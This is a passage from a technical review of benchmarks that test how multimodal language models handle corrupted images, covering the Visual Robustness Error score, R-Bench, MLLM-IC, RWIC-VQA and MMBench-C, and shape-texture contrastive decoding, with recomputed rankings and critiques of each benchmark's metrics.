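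PNP distorts the results for the individual corruptions too, because its nearly constant loss enters every average:

| Corruption | Relative drop, four models | Without PNP |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 24.9% | 21.9% |
| Zoom blur | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| Snow | 16.8% | 12.3% |
| Pixelation | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Brightness | 8.3% | 2.3% |

Shot noise seems three times as harmful as brightness when the average includes PNP, but it is nearly ten times as harmful for the other three models.

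### Visual Robustness Error

Mean corruption error needs a reference model that the field agrees on, so Ishmam and colleagues designed their own score, which combines five measures. A model's error on clean images, $E_0$, is 1 minus its VQA accuracy, and $E_l$ is its error under one corruption at level $l$.

| Measure | Definition | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| First-drop | $(E_1-E_0)/E_0$ | reaction to the mildest damage |
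| Range of error | $(\max E_l-\min E_l)/\min E_l$ | spread between best and worst level |
| Error rate | slope of the best-fitting line through the errors | how fast errors grow with severity |
| Average error | mean of $E_l$ | overall performance |
| Average difference | mean of $E_l-E_0$ over levels 1–5 | accuracy drop |

The five have different scales, so the next step squeezes each into the interval from 0 to 1. If $M'$ is a measure's raw value for one model and one corruption,

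$$M=\frac{M'-\min M'}{\max M'-\min M'},$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all models and corruptions in the table. Visual Robustness Error (VRE) averages each measure over the corruptions and adds the five results with weights that sum to 1. The default weight is 0.2 each, and users can change it. Someone who expects only slight damage might give more weight to first-drop, for example. Lower is better. With the default weights ViLT scores 0.221, BLIP 0.276, VLE 0.308 and PNP 0.712, and the paper concludes that ViLT is the most robust.

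Two steps in this calculation affect the ranking. One is that first-drop is divided by the clean error, and the range by the smallest error, which is usually the clean one. ViLT gets 28.7% of the clean questions wrong and LLaVA-13B 20.2%, so an equal loss counts about 1.4 times as much against LLaVA-13B. Under zoom blur at level 5, error rises by almost the same amount for ViLT (23.8 points) and LLaVA-13B (24.7 points), but the range is 0.83 for ViLT and 1.22 for LLaVA-13B. The division therefore penalizes models that are more accurate on clean images. The relative drop used in earlier suites tends to favor them, because it divides by accuracy instead of error.

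The other is the scaling to between 0 and 1, which makes each model's score depend on which others are in the table. Adding the two LLaVA models, for example, moves ViLT from 0.221 to 0.230. Adding a model can also widen the range of one measure more than another, which changes their relative weight in the score. PNP has by far the highest average error, and including it widens the range for that measure from 0.22 to 0.36. ViLT's average error is 6 points higher than LLaVA-7B's, and this difference counts for much less when PNP is in the table. VRE avoids a single reference model but in effect uses the whole table as its reference, including the row that is probably wrong.

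### Testing the case for ViLT

The supplement's error table contains enough to recompute VRE under other choices. "Plain differences" below means first-drop and range without the division.

| VRE, equal weights | ViLT | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 0.230 | 0.257 | 0.290 |
| Without PNP | 0.285 | 0.296 | 0.329 |
| All six, plain differences | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.254 |
| Without PNP, plain differences | 0.306 | 0.290 | 0.311 |

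Removing PNP more than halves ViLT's lead over LLaVA-7B. Removing the division puts LLaVA-7B ahead, narrowly if PNP is included and more clearly if it is not. ViLT's first place in VRE therefore depends on a formula that favours less accurate models.

ViLT still loses the least accuracy of the six models, in both absolute terms (6.7 points) and relative terms. It also keeps a small advantage in the error rate and in the undivided first-drop and range. LLaVA-7B overtakes it only through average error, which measures how good a model is rather than how much corruption changes it. In the paper's own experiment with the weights, a weight of 0.6 on average error likewise puts BLIP ahead of ViLT among the original four models.

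Training may explain some of ViLT's robustness. *ViLT* reports fine-tuning the model with RandAugment, which randomly alters training images. This is close to what Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to avoid or at least declare. ViLT still loses 28 points at the highest level of contrast change, compared with about 18 for LLaVA-13B.

The paper also argues that larger models are not more robust, since ViLT is the smallest model. But ViLT also differs from the others in design and training. The two LLaVA models make a closer comparison, and the larger one loses about a point more. Its lead shrinks from 1.5 points on clean images to 0.5 at level 5.

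A small drop in accuracy matters little to someone choosing a model for noisy or blurred photographs if the model's accuracy was low to begin with. LLaVA-13B is more accurate than ViLT in all 70 combinations of corruption and level, and at level 5 it averages 64.5%, compared with 58.0% for ViLT.

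## R-Bench: corruption from the camera to the model

MMCBench and the Visual Robustness Benchmark both use software to corrupt finished images. R-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2024, starts earlier, with the scene in front of the lens. It divides the image's path from there to the model into seven steps and lists what can go wrong at each, for a total of 33 corruptions.

| Step | Corruptions |
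|---|---|
| 1. Environment | motion blur, bright light, darkness, object blocking the subject |
| 2. Camera | lens blur, limited resolution, obstacle on the lens, shaking |
| 3. Analog-to-digital conversion | white, colour, impulse and multiplicative noise, clock jitter |
| 4. Source encoding | JPEG, JPEG2000, WebP, fewer colours, fewer grey levels |
| 5. Transmission | image blocks swapped, repeated, lost or filled in from their surroundings |
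| 6. Decoding | two kinds of saturation error, brightening, darkening, shifted mean |
| 7. Enhancement | Gaussian filter, colour diffusion, colour shift, neural-network denoising, over-sharpening, contrast change |

The last step covers damage caused by attempts to repair the image, such as artefacts from a denoising network. R-Bench omits fog, snow and frost, which ImageNet-C includes.

R-Bench's list of corruptions covers the whole route from the camera to the model, but each test image has only one corruption. The data record for each question holds a single corruption number and a single strength. A photograph sent from a moving car at night would be dark, blurred, noisy and compressed at once, and R-Bench has no such images.

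### Corruptions from a real camera

Li and colleagues photographed each scene twice to produce at least five of the corruptions: bright light, darkness, a blocking object, an obstacle on the lens, and a shaking camera. They mounted an industrial camera on a small wheeled robot and drove it around streets, garages and the insides of buildings. The robot took a good picture, the team introduced the disturbance, and the robot immediately took a second picture. Experts then threw out pairs whose pictures did not differ enough.

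The paper does not make clear whether the other three corruptions in the first two steps (motion blur, lens blur and limited resolution) are photographs or software effects. Its main text calls both steps "in-the-wild" and describes them as requiring real changes to the surroundings or the camera. But when it groups the corruptions by visual effect, it puts only the five above under "Wild" and the other three under blur and spatial changes. According to the appendix, everything that is not in-the-wild was simulated in Matlab, but it is unclear whether "in-the-wild" there means the two steps or the smaller group. The 25 corruptions in the later steps are software effects on either reading.

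The suite's main advantage over its predecessors is its use of real photographs, which avoids the assumption that a simulated smudge resembles a real one. But the photographs make comparisons harder because their scenes and questions are new, whereas many of the other images and questions come from existing test sets. If a model does badly on photographed corruptions, the questions may be harder. Discarding the pairs that looked too similar also removes the mildest corruptions.

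### The questions and the judge

The clean images come from seven existing collections, including COCO, MMBench and RealWorldQA, and from the robot's own pictures. Three image-quality networks filtered out images that were already damaged. Human experts kept an existing question only if they could answer it correctly, and otherwise wrote a new one.

This gave 1,485 questions: 495 multiple-choice questions, 495 open questions with short answers, and 495 captioning tasks. The abstract's figure of 2,970 seems to count each question twice, once for the clean image and once for the corrupted one. Each of the 33 corruptions has about 45 questions, or 15 of each type, so a score for a single corruption is very rough.

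A language model judges the answers, except that a program checks multiple-choice replies given as a letter. The judge decides whether any other multiple-choice reply matches the right option. It gives open answers 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully they match the correct answer, and uses the same scale to compare a caption with each entry in a list of correct descriptions. On their code page, Li and colleagues recommend OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge receives only text, so it can't tell whether a caption missing from the reference descriptions is true of the picture.

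### Absolute and relative robustness

Write $x$ for the clean image, $x'$ for the corrupted one, $y$ for the correct answer and $m$ for the model. Absolute robustness is the score on corrupted images:

$$R_a=\text{Score}\big(y,\,m(x')\big).$$

Relative robustness multiplies the score on the clean image by the agreement between the two answers:

$$R_r=\text{Score}\big(y,\,m(x)\big)\cdot\text{Score}\big(m(x),\,m(x')\big).$$

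Both are averages over the questions, and the final ranking uses the mean of the two. The first factor in $R_r$ is meant to stop a model from earning credit by repeating a mistake, which was the objection to MMCBench's measure of agreement.

On a multiple-choice question the product is 1 only if the model is right on the clean image and gives the same answer on the corrupted one. The average is then the share of questions it gets right both times, or clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers it keeps. Two invented models show the consequence:

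| | Right on clean images | Correct answers kept | $R_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Model B | 70% | 100% | 0.70 |

Model A loses a fifth of its correct answers under corruption and model B loses none, yet A ranks higher on relative robustness. A's absolute robustness is also higher, at 0.72 or more against B's 0.70 (assuming B gains no new correct answers), so A still ranks higher when the two scores are averaged. Relative robustness is a reasonable measure of how often a user can rely on a model in both conditions. It doesn't measure how much corruption affects the model and shouldn't be confused with the relative drop, which is 0% for B and up to 20% for A.

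Dividing $R_r$ by clean accuracy would give the share of answers kept. The dataset includes the clean images, and the scoring script takes answers for them as input, but the paper's results table gives no clean scores, so readers can't use it to calculate how far any model's score fell.

The second factor causes a further problem for captions, because two descriptions of the same picture rarely match completely, even when the picture is unchanged. GPT-4o's absolute caption scores are around 0.41, while its relative scores are between 0.21 and 0.23. Captioning each clean image twice would have shown how much of this gap comes from ordinary rewording.

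### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues tested 20 models, all long since superseded. GPT-4o came first on both measures, with 0.635 for absolute and 0.491 for relative robustness. These are the absolute scores of four of them, as printed:

| Model | Multiple choice (low / mid / high) | Open questions (low / mid / high) | Captions (low / mid / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.40 |
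| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.34 |
| InternVL2 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.35 |

GPT-4o's multiple-choice score falls by 8 points from low to high corruption strength, while its caption score falls by only 2. LLaVA-1.5's scores barely change on any task, and its score on open questions is highest at the strongest corruption level.

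Each question appears at only one corruption level, so the columns compare different questions as well as different levels. With about 165 multiple-choice questions per level, the standard error of GPT-4o's 8-point fall is between 4 and 5 points, so chance could easily account for much of the fall.

GPT-4o's steady decline may also be a mistake in the table. Each multiple-choice score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, and most rows fit totals of 170 questions at low strength, 161 at mid and 164 at high. GPT-4o's row fits only if its last two scores are swapped, because its "mid" score of 0.7744 is 127/164 and its "high" score of 0.7391 is 119/161. The corrected sequence would be 0.82, 0.74, 0.77, with a higher score at high strength than at mid. The rows for Gemini Pro, DeepSeek-VL, ShareGPT4V and Qwen1.5-VL have two numbers out of place in the same way,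 and each time the error turns an uneven sequence into a smooth decline. The paper's conclusion that performance gets worse with each level therefore looks weaker for multiple choice than the table suggests.

Models score highest on multiple choice and lowest on captions, and Li and colleagues also conclude from this that corruption does more harm as the output becomes more complex. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the three tasks are marked differently and people's scores fall in the same order, from 0.91 to 0.68 to 0.43. Without scores on clean images for comparison, the order mainly reflects how hard it is to get full marks on each task.

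### How far GPT-4o fell short of people

The human baseline comes from five participants. They first looked at examples of all 33 corruptions, then answered the questions in random order. Li and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest performers and averaged the other three participants' scores.

| Task | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.735 | 0.909 |
| Open questions | 0.712 | 0.678 |
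| Captions | 0.414 | 0.425 |

The overall gap is 5 points, and multiple choice accounts for all of it. GPT-4o is ahead on open questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to people wording their answers differently. The multiple-choice figure for GPT-4o doesn't match the main results table, which gives an average of 0.778. With that number, the multiple-choice gap shrinks from 17 points to 13.

People scored 0.671, 0.670 and 0.672 at the three corruption strengths. The highest strength is supposed to be severe enough to mislead people, but on average it did not mislead them. Either the strongest corruptions are milder than intended or the questions at that strength happened to be easier.

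By step, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | GPT-4o | People | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.578 | 0.625 | 4.7 |
| Camera | 0.572 | 0.602 | 3.0 |
| Analog-to-digital | 0.614 | 0.675 | 6.1 |
| Source encoding | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.7 |
| Transmission | 0.657 | 0.713 | 5.6 |
| Decoding | 0.620 | 0.708 | 8.8 |
| Enhancement | 0.634 | 0.692 | 5.8 |

GPT-4o, like most of the models, scores lowest on the environment and camera steps, but so do people. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in the questions or in information that nobody could recover, such as an object hidden behind an obstacle. Li and colleagues infer from the models' scores that these two steps do far more harm than the other five, and suggest that models had seen compressed and partly masked images in training but few photographs corrupted at the source. Relative to people, GPT-4o does worst on decoding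 errors, which are all software effects.

The five corruptions in the "Wild" group, which certainly come from a camera, make a stronger case for real photographs when taken alone. GPT-4o scores 0.533 on them and people score 0.629, the widest gap of any group. If every corruption has the same number of questions, the step averages imply that GPT-4o scores about 0.65 and people about 0.59 on the other three corruptions in the first two steps. The five therefore seem to be especially hard for the model, though this result rests on roughly 225 questions, one camera and three people.

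The photographed images also show why measured image quality is a poor guide to model performance. Scores from a quality-rating network changed little at the camera step, even though the models did badly there. An obstacle on the lens can cover what the question is about and leave the rest of the picture sharp.

### Later scores

Many later papers report a single "R-Bench" number that covers only part of the suite. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports absolute robustness on multiple choice, averaged over the three corruption strengths. The evaluation toolkit VLMEvalKit calls this part R-Bench-Dis. These scores can be compared with GPT-4o's 77.8% on multiple choice but not with its overall score of 0.635.

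| Model | Multiple choice, corrupted images | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1B | 60.4% | *InternVL3* |
| InternVL3, 8B | 74.1% | *InternVL3* |
| InternVL3, 78B | 77.4% | *InternVL3* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.2% | Hao and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | Hao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7% | Hao and colleagues |
| BAGEL | 61.6% | Hao and colleagues |
| CLEAR-RL | 67.1% | Hao and colleagues |

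The largest version of the openly available model in *InternVL3* (2025) roughly equals GPT-4o. The smallest version didn't improve in the successor, *InternVL3.5* (2025), where the 1-billion-parameter model scores 57.4%. The other scores come from *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained BAGEL, a model that can both read and generate images, to reconstruct a bad picture internally before answering. The resulting model, CLEAR-RL, beats plain BAGEL by more than 5 points. It beats BAGEL with a separate image-restoration program in front by 2 points, or about 10 questions.

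The R-Bench dataset contains clean images, severity levels and corruption categories, although Hao and colleagues criticise it for lacking all three. Their criticism does fairly describe how people use the benchmark, since the single score they usually report includes none of them.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran all three tasks in *Robust-R1*. Their model, which describes the damage in words before answering, scores 0.502 overall, against 0.485 for the Qwen2.5-VL-3B model it started from. They also tested models with vision encoders trained to resist deliberate attacks, which did worse than ordinary models. Robust-LLaVA scored 0.007 on captions at every corruption strength. It captions COCO photographs well in its own paper, so a score this close to zero suggests a faulty set-up more than a failure to cope with corruption.

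*Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, presents a model that repairs the image and then answers from the damaged and repaired versions together. Its reported overall score is 0.740, compared with 0.635 for GPT-4o in 2024. The whole advantage comes from captions, where Robust-U1 scores between 0.76 and 0.83. On the other two tasks it averages 0.71, below GPT-4o's 0.74. Its caption score is nearly double that of people, and differences in marking or caption style seem a more likely explanation than better vision. Robust-U1's training also included ImageNet-C and a set of synthetic corruptions that overlaps with R-Bench's list, so the test is closer to its training data than to a general-purpose model's.

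*Robust-U1* does supply the clean scores that the original paper left out, for this one model:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair switched off | 0.782 | 0.561 | 22.2 | 28% |
| Repair switched on | 0.787 | 0.740 | 4.7 | 6% |

These are drops in overall score, which combines all three tasks, so they aren't strictly drops in accuracy. The 28% drop probably overstates how much corruption hurts an ordinary model, because with repair off, Robust-U1 scores below untrained BAGEL's 0.577 on the corrupted images, perhaps because it was trained to rely on a repaired copy.

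Scores also depend on the judge. Tang and colleagues had three language models mark the same Robust-U1 answers, and the overall score ranged from 0.740 with GPT-3.5 to 0.712 with GPT-4o. The judge had a much larger effect on the caption results. From low to high corruption strength, the caption score fell by 6 points with GPT-3.5 and by more than 14 with GPT-4o.

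## MLLM-IC: forty corruptions and thirty-four capabilities

R-Bench pairs each question with a single corruption, so a low score for darkness may only mean that the 45 or so questions about dark pictures were hard. MLLM-IC goes back to software damage, which lets researchers ask the same question under every corruption. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, combined 40 corruption types with 34 capabilities, meaning kinds of skill that a question calls for. (Xinkuan Qiu is the first author here. The MMRobustness suite came from a different Qiu.)

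The 34 capabilities fall into five groups:

| Group | What the questions test |
|---|---|
| Global context sensing | the atmosphere or layout of the whole scene |
| Instance and part recognition | individual objects and their parts |
| Spatial perception | position, orientation and arrangement |
| Knowledge reasoning | conclusions that need outside knowledge |
| Logical reasoning | deduction, prediction and comparison from what is given |

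The forty corruptions and thirty-four capabilities form 1,360 combinations. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every picture has 200 corrupted versions. For some corruptions, the highest severity depends on what people can still recognise.

The full suite takes DeepSeek-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 75 hours on eight graphics cards. The paper's supplement introduces a reduced set, MLLM-IC-mini, with 50 questions per capability and 8.4% of the full material, which takes the same model 6.3 hours. If "capability" here means each of the 34, the reduced set has 1,700 questions and the full one about 20,000. If the model also answers every question on all 200 versions, both running times imply roughly half a second of card time per answer, which is plausible. All the accuracy figures for eleven models below come from the reduced set. Qiu, Kan and colleagues report that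 its overall trend matches that of the full set.

### Global, regional and pixel-level damage

MLLM-IC sorts its corruptions by how much of the picture a single operation covers.

| Level | How the operation works | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Global | the same change everywhere | blur, colour, geometric change, texture change |
| Regional | different changes in different areas | occlusion, weather, compression, shape change |
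| Pixel | an independent change to every pixel | noise |

Texture change covers sharpening and edge detection. Spatial corruptions include geometric change, which applies one transformation, such as a shear, to the whole image, and shape change, which warps separate areas by different amounts. Weather counts as regional because the software adds it as a layer that hides parts of the scene, often with some blur.

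The grouping draws on an experiment with image features. The researchers computed an average feature vector for each of 200 corruption types, then used t-SNE to plot the vectors as points on a plane and see which ones were close together. They did this first on CIFAR, a collection of very small labelled pictures, and then on 500 ImageNet images, and they report that the two plots agree. Because 200 is also 40 types times five severity levels, the points may represent the finished suite at every severity rather than a longer list of candidates.

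A t-SNE plot is good at showing which points are close neighbours, but the gaps between clusters mean much less and can look different when the method's settings change. More importantly, two corruptions can shift image features in a similar way and still do very different amounts of harm to a model's answers. In the results, the three levels are not informative about harm, although the nine families within them are. Family scores average 59.7% for global corruptions, 59.7% for regional ones and 58.0% for noise, and the global level contains both the most harmful family and the two mildest.

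### Results on the reduced set

The eleven models' average accuracy falls from 65.0% on clean images to 60.1% on corrupted ones, a drop of 4.9 points, or about 8% in relative terms. Newer models have since replaced all eleven. The table shows eight of the eleven. Its last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that corruption removes, assuming that guessing scores 25%, the rate for four answer options.

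| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop | Lost above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 | −2% | none |
| Otter | 44.9% | 41.6% | 3.3 | 7% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 3.9 | 6% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-VL, 7B | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 73.2% | 6.5 | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 78.7% | 71.9% | 6.8 | 9% | 13% |
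| mPLUG-Owl2 | 65.9% | 58.9% | 7.0 | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62.2% | 8.3 | 12% | 18% |

MiniGPT-4 would rank first for smallest accuracy drop, because it scores 0.6 points higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. But it does barely better than guessing on both, and a model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose. The 0.6-point rise is also well within sampling error, since the standard error of a score on 1,700 questions is about one point.

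Otter is a less obvious case of the same thing. It has the smallest drop of any model that clearly does better than guessing, but it started only about 20 points above the guessing level and lost a sixth of that margin. By that measure it is nearly as fragile as GPT-4o. The 25% guessing level is only an estimate, because models may answer some of these questions from the wording alone, and the supplement reports no accuracy with the images withheld. Excluding MiniGPT-4 raises the mean accuracy drop slightly, to 5.5 points.

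GPT-4o's figure also warrants some caution, because its overall corrupted score is 0.7 points below the unweighted average of its nine family scores. For the other ten models, the overall score is 0.3 to 0.9 points above that average, as one would expect if the milder families contain somewhat more corruption types. If GPT-4o followed the same pattern, its overall score would be about 63.5% and its drop would be 7 points, the same as mPLUG-Owl2's.

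The family scores differ far more than the overall drops do:

| Family | Mean accuracy, 11 models | Mean drop (points) | GPT-4o's drop | LLaVA-1.5's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1% | 9.9 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| Compression | 56.2% | 8.8 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| Texture change | 56.7% | 8.3 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Noise | 58.0% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Shape change | 59.3% | 5.7 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Occlusion | 61.5% | 3.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
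| Weather | 61.9% | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Colour | 63.2% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Geometric change | 63.9% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Blur does about nine times as much harm as geometric change, so an average over all 40 types depends heavily on how many are blurs and how many are colour or geometric changes.

GPT-4o loses 17 points on blurred images, falling from fourth of the eleven models on clean images to ninth, behind LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model by most other measures. Under noise it ranks fourth again. Its overall drop of 8 points therefore greatly understates how much blur affects it.

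### What the capability scores add

LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o have almost the same overall accuracy on corrupted images, 62.7% and 62.2%. The capability groups show how little they have in common:

| Corrupted images | 11-model mean | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global context sensing | 69.4% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Instance and part recognition | 61.8% | 67.6% | 57.8% |
| Logical reasoning | 61.6% | 66.1% | 61.3% |
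| Knowledge reasoning | 53.6% | 48.7% | 65.9% |
| Spatial perception | 53.0% | 55.9% | 57.2% |

GPT-4o scores 17 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on questions that need outside knowledge, but 10 points lower on recognising objects and their parts. LLaVA-1.5 would therefore have been the better choice for sorting damaged photographs by their contents, while GPT-4o would have been much better for answering questions about what a pictured object is used for.

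These are scores on corrupted images, and the supplement gives no clean accuracy for each group, so readers can't calculate how far accuracy drops. The Visual Robustness Benchmark's breakdown by question type has the same gap. Spatial questions have the lowest average, but they may be just as hard on clean images, and GPT-4o may also be weak at recognising objects in them.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues measured change within each group only for DeepSeek-VL. Between the mildest and most severe levels, blur reduced the model's accuracy by 0.25 on instance and part recognition and by 0.17 on spatial perception. The larger drop in recognition makes intuitive sense because telling a wren from a sparrow takes fine detail, which blur destroys, whereas a blurred cup is still to the left of a blurred plate. Geometric changes hardly affected accuracy on perception of the whole scene.

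How large the difference is depends on what the numbers mean. The supplement calls them a percentage drop, which suggests a relative one, but prints them as decimals. DeepSeek-VL also does better on recognition than on spatial questions, averaging 69.4% and 59.1% over all corruptions, so it has further to fall. Using those averages as rough starting points and 25% as the guessing level:

| Reading of the two numbers | Recognition: lost above guessing | Spatial: lost above guessing |
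|---|---|---|
| Relative drops of 25% and 17% | about 39% | about 29% |
| Accuracy drops of 25 and 17 points | about 56% | about 50% |

Blur is clearly harder on recognition under the first reading, but under the second, most of the difference comes from the two scores' different starting points. The comparison also begins at level 1 instead of the clean image, as does the average drop that Malik and colleagues used.

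Qiu, Kan and colleagues suggest using such a grid to predict how a model will do in a particular job, such as photographing individual players at a sports event, which requires recognising people in blurred pictures. This is sensible for the five broad groups, but the reduced set is too small for the finer cells. It has only 50 different questions for each capability under each corruption, and a score of 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points. Repeating the questions at five severity levels helps less than adding new questions would, because a question that is hard at one level is usually hard at the next. The full set has about twelve times as many questions, which would reduce the error to about 2 points.

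### Real and synthetic motion blur

All these figures come from images corrupted by software. Qiu, Kan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far synthetic corruption differs from real corruption, mainly because there is no suitable set of naturally corrupted images. They ran a small preliminary study on motion blur using RealBlur, a dataset for training deblurring programs that contains both really blurred photographs and sharp reference photographs. They added synthetic motion blur at level 2 to 4,913 of the sharp photographs and compared the resulting sets.

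They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which people mostly use to judge image generators. A neural network called Inception turns every picture into a feature vector. If one set of vectors has mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, and the other has $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0.

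| Sets compared | FID | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Real blur and synthetic blur | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 | 4.8 |
| Sharp and synthetic blur | 26.8 | 5.2 |

Pictures with synthetic blur are closer to pictures with real blur than sharp pictures are, and both kinds of blurred picture are about equally far from the sharp ones. According to the supplement, synthetic corruptions therefore approximate real ones faithfully.

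The numbers support a weaker claim. FID is a squared distance, so it is fairer to compare square roots. By that measure, the synthetic blur is 4.0 from the real blur, the unblurred pictures are 4.8 from the real blur, and the synthetic blur is 5.2 from the unblurred pictures. The synthetic blur is therefore 83% as far from the real blur as the unblurred pictures are, whereas a close imitation would be a very short distance away. The FID between two random halves of the really blurred pictures would have been a useful addition, because it would show how small FID gets when there is no difference to find.

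The researchers compared only one of the 40 types, motion blur, and only at one level. Simulated motion blur usually smears the picture along a straight line, whereas a hand-held camera can move in a curve during the exposure. Rain, haze and sensor noise would each need their own comparison.

Even a very low FID would leave the main question open, because no model answered questions about these pictures. FID compares whole sets of images, but a question usually depends on one detail, such as a number on a door. Two blurs can look alike on average even if only one leaves the number readable. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, that altering images can sometimes improve a model's performance, so image quality and answer accuracy don't always change together. A direct test would ask a model the same question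 with the real blur and with the synthetic one, and count how often it fails on both. The images for such a test already exist where RealBlur has a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene. Li and colleagues had photographed scenes twice for R-Bench, but they didn't make a synthetic copy of each disturbance to compare.

### RWIC-VQA and MMBench-C

The supplement to MLLM-IC announced a set of real damaged photographs for a future version. The group's next paper, *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026), introduced such a set, called RWIC-VQA (Real-World Image Corruption VQA). In its supplement, the group now argues that synthetic distortions do not reflect the complex damage found in practice, and that tests relying on them greatly underrepresent the difficulty. The group gives no measurement to support this, and only the blur study supported its earlier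 claim that synthetic damage was faithful to real damage.

RWIC-VQA has 1,153 multiple-choice questions about pictures with noise, blur, rain, snow or haze. The pictures come from seven public image-restoration datasets, including RealBlur and SIDD, a set of noisy smartphone photographs. GPT-4o wrote seven kinds of questions, including naming the main subject, reading text, comparing objects and recognising an action. It also received a clean picture of the same scene where one existed, which should have kept it from basing questions on a misreading. People then checked every question and corrected the counting and relational ones, which GPT-4o often got wrong.

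GPT-4o tends to ask about things it can make out, so for pictures without a clean counterpart, the questions probably favour details still visible despite the damage. This bias would make the set easier than a user's own questions about the same pictures, and it is hard to remove by checking.

For the synthetic side, the researchers corrupted MMBench, an existing multiple-choice test, and called the result MMBench-C. The design of the two sets limits what a comparison of their scores can show:

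| | RWIC-VQA | MMBench-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source of damage | cameras and weather | software |
| Kinds of damage | noise, blur, rain, snow, haze | noise, blur, colour distortion, geometric distortion |
| Strength | whatever the photographs have | the highest level, or an equally drastic setting |
| Clean version of each picture | only for some | yes |
| Questions | written by GPT-4o for these pictures | taken from MMBench |

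Only noise and blur occur in both MMBench-C and RWIC-VQA. A model's lower score on MMBench-C might come from the much stronger damage or from harder questions, and equal scores might mean that these differences cancelled out. An accuracy drop also can't be calculated for the whole of RWIC-VQA, because some of its photographs have no clean counterpart. Comparing the two sets can still show whether the same models, or the same repair methods, do best on both real and synthetic noise and blur. If they do, that would be a good argument for continuing to use synthetic damage, which is much easier to produce.

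MMBench-C's eight corruptions also include two that no camera makes by accident: swapping the colour channels and inverting all the colours, as in a photographic negative. Both can make the original answer to a colour question wrong. Ishmam and colleagues left out grayscale because it causes the same problem.

### Shape-texture contrastive decoding

The 2026 paper is mainly about a way to make existing models cope better without retraining. It builds on visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes. At each step of writing an answer, a model gives every possible next token a score. VCD computes the scores twice, for the picture $v$ and for a copy $v'$ buried in noise, and combines them:

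$$\text{new score}(y)=(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y\mid v)-\alpha\,\ell(y\mid v').$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for token $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A word that scores highly even when the picture is unreadable probably comes from language patterns the model has learned, so the subtraction lowers its score.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues replace the noisy copy with an edge drawing, which keeps the shapes but removes the texture, and a jigsaw of shuffled tiles, which keeps the texture but breaks up the shapes. They propose that some corruptions push a model towards objects with a similar outline and others towards objects with a similar surface, so that it mistakes a dog in a damaged picture for a wolf or a bear. The method weights the two corrections by how informative each copy's scores seem to be. It takes about 1.5 times as long as VCD because it processes three versions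 of the picture.

The supplement reports consistent gains on the weather pictures in RWIC-VQA. It gives numbers for LLaVA-1.5 on synthetic damage, and most of the improvement there is common to all the contrastive methods:

| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary decoding | VCD | Shape-texture method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, occlusion | 81.7% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy, compression | 62.7% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
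| Accuracy, two corruptions at once | 45.5% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Captions naming an absent object | 28.0% | 26.2% | 22.1% |

On the three accuracy rows, VCD improves on ordinary decoding by three to five times as much as the new method improves on VCD. Part of VCD's gain may have little to do with images, because contrastive methods usually also discard improbable tokens before choosing one, and this alone helps a model that otherwise picks its words partly at random. On captions for corrupted COCO photographs, the new method improves on VCD by more than VCD improves on ordinary decoding, which is better evidence for the shape-texture idea.

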